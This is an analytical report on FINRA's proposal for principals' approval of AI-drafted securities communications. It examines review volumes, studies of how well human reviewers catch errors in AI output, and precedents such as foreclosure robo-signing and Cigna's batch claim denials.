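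The average time for items filed before use fell by more than half in two years, although firms sent in 8% more required filings in 2025 than in 2023. FINRA does not attribute the fall to any one cause. It mentions that it is exploring AI to make its reviews more efficient, but does not connect this with the shorter times. A small surplus of review capacity, kept up for two years, could be enough to explain the fall. On the estimates above, staff could have cut the backlog by 4,800 items by completing about 4% more reviews than there were new filings. A similarly small deficit could lengthen the queue just as much.

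These times include waiting as well as reading, so they do not show how long FINRA's staff spent on each item. FINRA reports its non-compliance rates for the three years combined, so the data also do not show whether faster reviews were less thorough.

FINRA's staff can also tolerate delay better than a principal can. Firms are already using nearly all the material in FINRA's queue, so a slow reply doesn't hold up their campaigns. A draft that needs a principal's approval can't go out until the principal approves it, so the principal is under more pressure to hurry.

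### How much AI-drafted material firms produce

There appears to be no public count of AI-drafted items in firms' approval queues. Supporters of FINRA's proposal cite a rise in volume but offer little measurement of it.

FINRA refers only to the "potential" speed and volume of AI-generated communications. The International Council for Derivative Trading wrongly says the notice records that firms now generate communications "at machine speed". People who work with these reviews describe a growing load. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, wrote to FINRA of a "growing volume" of digital and technology-assisted content. *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* points to how much content representatives and third parties can create relative to the staff who review it. These accounts deserve some weight, but they do not establish how large the increase is or how much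 of it comes from AI.

The closest measure of volume is the number of communications that firms file with FINRA, including voluntary filings. This was 64,479 in 2021 and 63,613 in 2023. It rose 13% to 71,875 in 2024, then fell 5% to 68,414 in 2025. The number of communications FINRA staff reviewed, reported separately in FINRA's *Key Statistics*, rose from 64,841 in 2020 to 75,125 in 2024. Neither series shows an increase close to a hundredfold. Because 96% of the 2025 filings concerned registered investment company products, such as mutual funds and variable annuities, the filings also suggest that fund marketing has not yet multiplied.

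Filings are a poor guide to other material, however. E-mails, instant messages and texts made up only 4,376 of the 2025 filings, and firms do not have to file correspondence or most promotions of individual stocks. Filings are also unevenly spread. Firms that made required filings from 2023 to 2025 submitted an average of 299 each, but the median was eight. If approval queues are similarly uneven, overload is a serious problem for a few firms but unlikely at most.

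Surveys and regulatory reports show that many more firms are using AI, but contain little data on how much those firms write with it. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reported that a quarter of FINRA's member firms had told the regulator they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure covers every kind of use. FINRA's previous annual report listed drafting among the common uses but put summarizing and extracting information first, according to the law firm Covington.

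Investment advisers report wider use. In 2025, 40% had formally adopted AI tools for internal purposes and 5% used AI to support client interactions, Business Wire reported. By spring 2026, 80% had adopted AI tools, according to the Investment Adviser Association. InvestmentNews' *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* reports that 70% restricted AI to internal work, such as drafting communications or summarizing research, and 10% allowed client-facing or external use. An "internal" draft can still reach a client after an employee edits it, so the 10% probably understates how many firms send clients text first drafted by AI. Only 48% of the firms had a formal policy or procedure for human oversight of AI output. The respondents came from the association's members and the contacts of two compliance companies, so they may not represent advisers generally. The adoption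 figures also don't measure how many communications each firm drafts with AI.

Much larger published figures count all the communications that firms retain. SIFMA, a securities industry trade body, surveyed firms on the cost of keeping records. FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules* reports that large firms retained up to 28 million communications on a single weekday. Very few of these can have been waiting for a principal's approval, since the records also include ordinary e-mail, chat and video. FindKnowDo gives the yearly equivalent as over one trillion, but 28 million on each of 260 weekdays is about 7.3 billion. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) describes the surveys as small and informal.

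The approval duty may be keeping volumes low. A firm that knows its principal can review 30 items a day has little reason to produce 3,000, so low volumes under the present rule do not show that volumes would stay low without it. The 3,000-draft example is best treated as a test of what would happen if firms used the capacity they already have.

### One cause, thousands of faults

A hundred representatives who write their own letters make mostly separate mistakes. One may forget a fund's charges while another exaggerates its returns. A single AI tool can put the same mistake in every letter. This kind of error, a shared-cause fault, can occur when the tool's instructions omit a risk, its data source gives an old fee, or a model update changes how it describes returns.

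Suppose 1% of 3,000 daily drafts are faulty on average. If the faults are independent, about 30 drafts are faulty each day, and almost always between 15 and 45. If the faults share a cause that affects every draft on one day in 100, the average is still 1%, but investors receive no faulty messages on 99 days and 3,000 on the remaining day.

Whether faults are independent or share a cause changes what a principal can achieve by reading only some of the drafts. If faults are independent, a principal who reads 30 drafts a day will find a faulty one about every three days, but catching it leaves the other faulty drafts in place. If faults share a cause, every draft the principal reads on a bad day has the same fault, and a principal who recognizes it in one draft can stop all 3,000 if they are able to halt the tool. A principal who does not recognize that kind of fault gains nothing from reading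 more copies.

Errors in human drafting can also share a cause. If a firm's research department circulates a memo with the wrong fee, every representative who trusts it will repeat the error. A template can repeat an error thousands of times, but always in the same words, so the firm can find every copy by searching for the sentence. A language model may omit the same risk from 3,000 differently worded notes, so the firm has no single sentence to search for. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, can also build on their own errors, a risk FINRA raised in its latest oversight report, according to Almazora. An invented performance figure in the first step might reappear in a chart, a summary and an e-mail.

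Gupta, who works in quantitative finance and model risk, argues in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the debate over pre-approval should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system behind its communications. The argument is strongest for faults that share a cause, because correcting the cause takes far less work than correcting each message. It is weaker for faults that depend on one client's circumstances or on one representative's unusual request.

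### Drafts that all look careful

A principal reading a colleague's letter notices misspellings, clumsy sentences and figures that do not add up. These slips may be harmless, but they suggest that the author was careless and that the rest needs a closer look. A language model usually writes smoothly whether or not its facts are right, and it can make a careless person's draft read just as smoothly.

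Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of human drafts are non-compliant, and that half of the non-compliant drafts look careless, as do 10% of the compliant ones. Then 14% of all drafts look careless, and about 36% of those are non-compliant. A principal who has time to read only the careless-looking drafts will see half of the non-compliant ones. If a model polishes every draft without correcting its substance, no draft will look careless, and a principal who reads 14% of them at random will see, on average, only 14% of the non-compliant ones.

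How much the loss of surface signs matters depends on how well carelessness predicted faults, and a well-written exaggeration was always hard to spot this way. Principals can also use other signs, such as the product or the presence of performance figures. An AI tool may also make faults less common if it reliably inserts disclosures that people forget. The loss matters most when time is short, because a principal with 12 minutes can check the substance, while one with 7.2 seconds has little to go on except appearance.

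### Could firms simply generate less?

A firm chooses how many drafts its tools produce. Without a limit or a charge, each representative gains from sending one more draft, while everyone shares the resulting delay. The firm could set a daily limit equal to what its principals can read and make representatives compete for the places, or it could charge each sales team for review. If a principal costs the firm an assumed $150,000 a year and reviews 30 items a day for 250 days, each review costs $20. A team that had to pay this for every draft would probably submit fewer and better ones.

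FINRA expects that its proposal may benefit investors by increasing the "volume and specificity" of informative material and helping them find products that suit them. It does not estimate that benefit, and more marketing could as easily distract investors as inform them. But a limit on volume could hurt a firm that needs to send many different messages quickly during a market crash, and a broker-dealer that limits itself may lose business to investment advisers that do not need a principal's approval.

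But much of the material that customers most benefit from having in volume, such as replies to individual questions and plain explanations of an account or a market event, already falls outside the pre-approval duty. The rest is mainly promotional material for a wider audience, and few firms can urgently need 3,000 different promotions a day. The objection is therefore a good one for mass marketing, but it is less convincing for large firms with hundreds of representatives on social media, where a modest number of posts from each person can overwhelm a small review team.

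A limit on retail communications could also lead representatives to send promotions as correspondence, to groups of 25 or fewer. The firm's approval queue would then shrink, but investors would not receive fewer messages.

The approval duty can limit volume only if each approval takes real time. If every item required 12 minutes of review, one principal could approve only 30 a day, however many the firm's tools could write. Rule 2210 sets no minimum review time, so a firm with one principal could produce 3,000 items a day and still have an approval on record for each.

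## What people miss when they check machine drafts

A principal who spends the full 12 minutes on a draft may still miss what is wrong with it. Researchers have studied this by planting errors in AI output and asking doctors, programmers and other reviewers to check it. In the three experiments closest to a principal's work, reviewers missed more than half of the planted errors that were not obvious. None of these experiments tested securities principals or used marketing text, so their miss rates may not apply to principals.

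### Doctors approving replies to patients

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient does much the same job as a principal. The doctor reads a fluent draft, decides whether it is fit to send, and is responsible for it afterwards.

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues simulated this task by giving 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies each, four of which contained a serious error. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to address urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. On average, a doctor missed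 two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 addressed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and at most 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer has checked the substance, and a firm that counts a principal's edits as proof of review could be wrong.

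The study was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive the replies. All of them worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many of these errors they would have made writing alone. A doctor who did not know the current vaccine guidance might have given the outdated advice anyway.

Newer studies of the same task look less alarming. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft, or telling the model how to revise it. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice, though the researchers saw some automation bias. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing by hand but introduced new errors. A principal who returns a draft with the note "add the risks" would therefore need to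 read the whole revised version.

Clinicians also seem to avoid some bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 before that selection. They may have recognized the bad drafts, or they may have used drafts mainly for simple questions, where the model makes fewer errors. Either way, they could ignore a draft and write their own reply, and many did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. A principal, however, has to decide on every draft in the queue.

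### Faults that pass the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each participant used an AI coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the last two it had a silent fault, which broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

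Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the fault and 3.5 when they did not.

An obvious failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are small numbers, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

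A principal could make a similar mistake if software screens the drafts first. A green mark may mean only that the standard disclosures are present, but the principal might also take it to mean that the recommendation has a reasonable basis, which the software did not test.

*EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to verify an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A principal with the same error rates would approve 56% of non-compliant drafts and 90% of compliant ones. If 10% of all drafts were non-compliant, about 6.5% of the approved drafts would be. The experts also often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

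The fault in fund marketing is often an omission, such as a missing risk or charge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of false statements. It also cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. That suggests giving a principal the prospectus along with the draft, although the two studies' tasks differed too much to show how much the source document helped.

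### Deference, fatigue and rarity

Automation bias affects even people who have learned about it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, or 28 points per altered case if the errors lowered scores only on those three cases.

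The comparison group had sound advice rather than none, so some of this gap may come from lacking help rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* separates the two with an experiment in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals to significantly below their baseline.

People detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called vigilance decline. In Norman Mackworth's clock test of 1948, the classic demonstration, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader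 moves on. A draft also stays on the screen, so tired principals would miss a fault because they stopped reading too soon, not because it had disappeared.

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

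When faults become rarer, the number that get past the checker still falls. Wolfe's volunteers would miss 35 targets if 500 of 1,000 images contained one, and three if only ten did. They would catch 93% of the targets in the first case and only 70% in the second. If the same thing happens with text, a firm that improves its drafting tool will send out fewer faulty messages, but its principals will catch a smaller share of the faulty drafts.

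### Why a sensible reviewer checks good drafts less

A reviewer may also decide to check less, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models that decision. Suppose a share q of drafts is faulty and a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, so that a reviewer who checks for V minutes misses it with probability e^(−V/κ). A fault costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes to deal with if it gets out. Another minute of checking pays for itself until

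q e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R).

The left side is the share of all drafts that go out with a fault. The right side doesn't contain q, so if the reviewer follows this rule, that share is the same whether the drafting tool is good or bad. In Lijo's example, with κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, it is about 0.85%. The reviewer checks each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% are faulty and about four minutes if 2% are. A better tool therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the share of faulty drafts that go out, until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts are faulty and checking is no longer worthwhile.

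This depends on the reviewer knowing the tool's error rate. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are faulty when the true figure is 10% will check each for less than a minute and let through 8.5% instead of 0.85%.

Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, not people, using short briefs with figures from companies' SEC filings. When Lijo told the reviewing model that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate.

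When drafts are queued for review, each minute spent checking one delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026), which is also a model rather than an experiment, shows how this leads reviewers to check only the drafts that look riskiest. In Lijo's example, if delay made each minute of checking five times as burdensome and someone else did the repairs, the share of drafts that went out faulty would rise to about 4%.

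There is much less evidence from people. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they checked less when they were in a hurry. But none of the experiments with human reviewers of AI drafts varied how many drafts each person had to check or how long they had for each. This is the most important gap in the research for a principal with thousands of drafts.

### Drawing attention to doubtful claims

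Software could highlight the claims in a draft that the model was least sure of. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Shading individual words by the model's uncertainty made people agree with the model more. Showing uncertainty for each step of the reasoning made people do less fact-checking, such as searching the web. Neither display reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard. Models are also often confident when they are wrong, and then the highlights draw the reader's attention away from the error.

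Highlighting the evidence for a claim may be more useful. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students verified a model's answers faster when highlights linked each answer to the supporting facts in the question. For a fund advertisement, the equivalent would be a link from each performance figure to its source.

In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This supports the worry that a model that polishes every draft removes visible flaws that would have made a principal look more closely.

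### Making reviewers commit to a judgment first

Some systems make people think before they can accept a machine's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three such designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with only showing explanations. The benefit was greater for people who like demanding mental work.

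However, the designs also made people reject more correct suggestions, so people using them did no better overall than people without AI, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

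The prompt reviewers are given affects how much they over-rely on an AI, and they are poor judges of which prompt works best. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for pieces of writing. A prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but participants thought a different prompt was more helpful.

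A principal could adapt the method by listing, before opening the draft, the risks and charges that a fund's advertisement must mention. The experiments above did not test this, but it fits what Fox and colleagues found with AI reviewers of medical notes. The reviewers were poor at noticing omissions when asked whether anything was missing, and better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note.

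### Planted faults, slower reviews and lower quotas

Planting known faults can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Putting the extra trials in one block or scattering them throughout made little difference.

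In a second experiment with two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted more often. A firm that planted only drafts with missing disclosures might therefore do little to help its principals notice unsupported recommendations. The extra work would be moderate at the volume people write. If a principal reviews 30 drafts a day and 1% are faulty, adding three planted drafts would raise the faulty share to 10% and add 36 minutes of review. At 3,000 drafts a day, reaching the same share would take 300 planted drafts.

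Other results are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection beyond what screening every image twice achieved. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. Incentives may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people were better at finding rare targets when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

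One of the failed remedies was to force people to respond more slowly. Approval software could do the same by disabling the "approve" button for a few minutes, an obvious response to 7-second reviews, but principals may spend that time waiting instead of reading.

For the same reason, a lower quota would probably help only principals who use the extra time to check. None of these experiments tested lower quotas. The programmers who fixed a silent fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. But some of the extra time went to the repair, and the more careful people may have chosen to take longer.

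Training has a mixed record. The Pakistani doctors' 20-hour course did not protect them from wrong advice. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people learned which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. The participants got better at anticipating its errors, but the combined accuracy of person and model showed no improvement. Feedback on actual mistakes may work better. Dissanayake's programmers fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though practice could explain part of the rise.

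### Specialists do better, but not well

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten images, which established trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

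| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced readers were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to resist a wrong suggestion. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who saw only those cases would not have known about this difference. Skill also mattered in the programming experiment, where beginners fixed 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A principal's knowledge of securities therefore probably matters more than familiarity with the drafting tool.

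Specialists can also be too skeptical of machine drafts. People often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and Medical Economics reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. A senior principal might reject sound AI drafts that a junior colleague would rightly approve.

### When people and AI work well together

In the most favorable large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an AI tool commented on clinicians' work during ordinary visits at 15 clinics. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They also learned from it, since the share of visits that initially set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. This is good evidence for letting software check a person's work, but we can learn little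 from it about how well people check software's work.

Laboratory results may also overstate how much people defer to AI in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied an AI's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the AI's help from the notes of those who did not. These doctors did not appear to substitute the AI's judgment for their own, though doctors who avoid copying can still miss errors.

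Whether a person and an AI do better together seems to depend on which of them is better at the task alone. According to *Medical Economics*, combining the two tends to help when the person is better, but when the AI is better, a human who double-checks it makes the results worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial that fits this pattern. Doctors diagnosed better with an AI opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw it before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone.

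For marketing text, whether software or a principal is the better checker probably depends on the fault. Software may well be better at finding a missing standard disclosure in the 3,000th draft of the day. A principal is more likely to know that the firm has just become a market maker in the stock, or that the clients on the mailing list are mostly retired. A principal may therefore add much more by checking the basis for a recommendation than by spending the same time rechecking the software's work on disclosures.

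### From doctors and programmers to principals

Some of these findings should apply to principals fairly directly. Reviewers in every profession tested missed many faults in plausible output, and the programmers' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. A principal's assurance that the drafts looked fine is equally weak evidence of their quality.

The miss rates transfer much less well to principals, who have some advantages over the participants. The doctors and programmers were using AI to finish their own work, and checking its output slowed them down. A principal reviews somebody else's draft against written standards and may face discipline for approving a bad one, while none of the experiments put a participant's license at risk.

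Other differences count against the principal. In Biro's study, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and in the programming study two-thirds of the tasks were, so participants met faults far more often than a principal with a good drafting tool would. Participants could also recognize the blood clot and the child's diabetes from the patient's own message, whereas a principal can find an undisclosed conflict of interest only by looking outside the draft. The studies of rare targets used letters and X-ray images, which people search differently from a page of prose.

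None of the draft-checking experiments gave reviewers the same faults in text by a colleague, so they do not show that people check AI drafts less well than human ones. FINRA's findings on filed communications suggest that principals were already passing faulty material before AI drafting was common. A firm could test how labeling and volume affect its own principals' reviews by planting identical faults in drafts labeled as human or AI work, and randomly assigning principals to review 30 or 300 of them a day.

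## What the record of mass sign-off shows

The best data on principals themselves come from FINRA's reviews of filed communications, each of which a principal should already have approved. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA found that about 17,300 of the 172,898 items filed after first use, or 10%, were non-compliant. That is an average of 23 every business day, and investors may already have read them.

### What the filing data cover

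The non-compliance rate for communications filed before first use was much higher, at 24% of 4,501, but new firms account for most of the difference. Firms in their first year of membership submitted 1,295 of these filings, and 889 of them, or 69%, were non-compliant. Among the other 3,206, about 190 were non-compliant, or roughly 6%. Established firms' advance filings therefore had a lower non-compliance rate than material filed after use.

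FINRA proposes to let firms file fund advertisements that contain self-published performance rankings after first use instead of before. It considers the risk low, partly because 13% of these filings were non-compliant, compared with 24% of all advance filings. But 13% is more than double the rate for advance filings when the new firms are excluded, and slightly above the rate for items filed after use.

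New firms' principals may do badly because they have little experience with FINRA's standards. The material they file also differs, because a new firm must file everything it distributes widely, including its first website, while an established firm files mainly promotions of particular products and can reuse items FINRA has already reviewed. The 69% figure comes from only 153 firms, so it is weak evidence about principals in general.

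The 10% figure has limits too. It covers only required filings, about 150,000 of which concerned registered funds and similar products, and it mainly reflects approvals at the few firms that file most. FINRA counts both technical and substantive violations without publishing the split, so a missing firm name could count the same as a promise of guaranteed returns. But the staff's letters commonly deal with misleading language, inadequate risk disclosure and the presentation of performance, so many of the faults are probably substantive.

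### Why 10% does not measure the principal

Suppose a share b of drafts is faulty before review. A principal catches a share s of the faulty drafts, drops them, and approves everything else. The faulty drafts that survive are b(1 − s) of the original pile, and the approved drafts are 1 − bs of it. The share of approved drafts that are faulty is therefore

r = b(1 − s) / (1 − bs).

FINRA's data give r but not b or s. The table shows some combinations of b and s that produce a rate of 10%. The last column applies when the principal has faulty drafts corrected instead of dropping them, which makes r equal to b(1 − s).

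| Drafts faulty before review (b) | Sensitivity if the principal drops faulty drafts | Sensitivity if the principal has them corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 19% | 17% |
| 20% | 56% | 50% |
| 30% | 74% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% | 80% |

FINRA's 10% rate could result whether principals catch no faults or three-quarters of them. The rate might also stay the same if an AI tool doubled the share of faulty drafts and principals became more careful.

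The formula does set a minimum for b. Unless principals are more likely to reject good drafts than bad ones, approval cannot raise the share of drafts that are faulty, so b is at least as large as r. At least 69% of the first-year firms' drafts must therefore have been faulty before approval. If their principals had caught three-quarters of the faulty drafts, about 90% of all drafts would have had to be faulty. That is possible for firms writing their first advertisements, but it seems more likely that the principals missed a good share of the faulty drafts.

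Firms already have the number missing from FINRA's data, which is how many drafts their principals reject or send back. If a principal rejects 200 of 1,000 drafts, each for a genuine fault, and FINRA finds fault with 80 of the remaining 800, then 280 drafts were faulty and the principal caught 71% of them. If a principal at another firm rejects nothing and FINRA finds fault with 100 of 1,000 drafts, that principal caught none of the faulty ones. Both firms have a 10% fault rate in FINRA's data. FINRA asks the public for empirical evidence on its proposal but doesn't ask for the number of drafts rejected or sent back.

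The duty could be useful even at a sensitivity of zero, because the prospect of review may have deterred people from writing worse drafts. One test would be to compare promotional items that need approval with similar ones that do not, such as posts on interactive forums. But firms do not have to file forum posts, so FINRA has no equivalent fault rate for them.

### Foreclosure affidavits at 400 a day

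Mortgage lenders found out around 2010 what happens when one person has to sign hundreds of items a day, which the filing data do not show. In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, lenders had to go to court to foreclose on a home. Typically, an employee of the mortgage servicer, the company that administers the loan, swore in an affidavit that the company held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. Judges routinely decided these cases on the documents without a trial, so the outcome depended heavily on the affidavit.

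The US Department of Housing and Urban Development's inspector general (HUD OIG) investigated the five largest servicers of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. HUD OIG's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) cites sworn testimony from the head of Ally's foreclosure team, who signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month. Each affidavit stated that he had personal knowledge of the facts, but he did not. At 400 a day, he had 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The practice became known as robo-signing.

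Some signers at Wells Fargo handled up to 600 documents a day, according to HUD OIG's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Most checked only that their own names were typed correctly. The bank had given them the title "vice president of loan documentation" so that they could sign, and one had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. Notaries were supposed to watch each person sign, but they stamped up to 1,000 documents a day, and some stamped documents that nobody had signed, so notarization added little protection. They received the day's documents by 12:30 p.m. and had to finish by 2 p.m.

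Management's deadlines contributed to this, along with volume. When the signers told senior managers that they could not handle the work, management responded in March 2008 by cutting the processing time from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Staff received the affidavits at 9 a.m., had to sign them by noon, and were encouraged by e-mail to set aside 30 minutes a day to do it. They often had more than 100 to sign, which allows less than 18 seconds each in 30 minutes.

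One middle manager and her staff began reading and verifying affidavits before signing them, in a planned two-week trial to show how many more people the department needed for proper review. Within a few days the backlog was large enough for senior managers to notice, and they ordered her to go back to signing without reading. The existing staff could not properly review that volume, but management chose to give up the review instead of hiring people or slowing the foreclosures.

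Signers were subject to penalties because they were swearing to facts in court, but enforcement came late. HUD OIG's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) found that all five servicers had used flawed processes, affecting 34,357 insurance claims worth $4.1 billion in the two years to September 2010. The five companies then settled with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general. They had to provide $20 billion in relief to homeowners and pay $5 billion in cash, according to the Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*. The settlement covered many other servicing abuses, so the total was not for robo-signing alone.

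The settlement also tried to restore the review by requiring signers to have personal knowledge of what they swore to and to have examined reliable evidence of the default. A servicer that broke the agreement could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or $5 million for some repeat violations. But even under a new procedure, signers can easily fail to check the original records. After Wells Fargo retrained its signers in late 2010, HUD OIG was still concerned that some were checking figures against a screen of compiled data instead of the underlying books. A principal who compares an AI draft with an AI summary of the fund's prospectus would have the same problem.

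The investigators proved that the signers did not check the affidavits, but that does not prove the affidavits were wrong. Ally said in October 2010 that it had found no evidence of inappropriate foreclosures. At Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, though, investigators found some debts that were unsupported or added up incorrectly. The companies also obstructed the investigation. Ally's lawyers refused interviews, and Wells Fargo's managers and attorneys sat in on some staff interviews.

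### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor at a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors handled these reviews at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. A program called PXDX compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. The program flagged mismatches, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

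According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A ten-minute review of each claim would have taken 50,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, about 3,000 per working day. The illustrative queue of AI drafts has the same number of items, which would leave a single principal 7.2 seconds for each.

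Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The Hospitalist, which reported on a lawsuit by two Cigna customers, wrote that the company has also said it uses the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures. A former executive told ProPublica that Cigna's account made no sense, because the company had been paying these claims before it introduced the system. Much of the evidence comes from former employees, several of them anonymous, but the figures come from the company's own spreadsheets.

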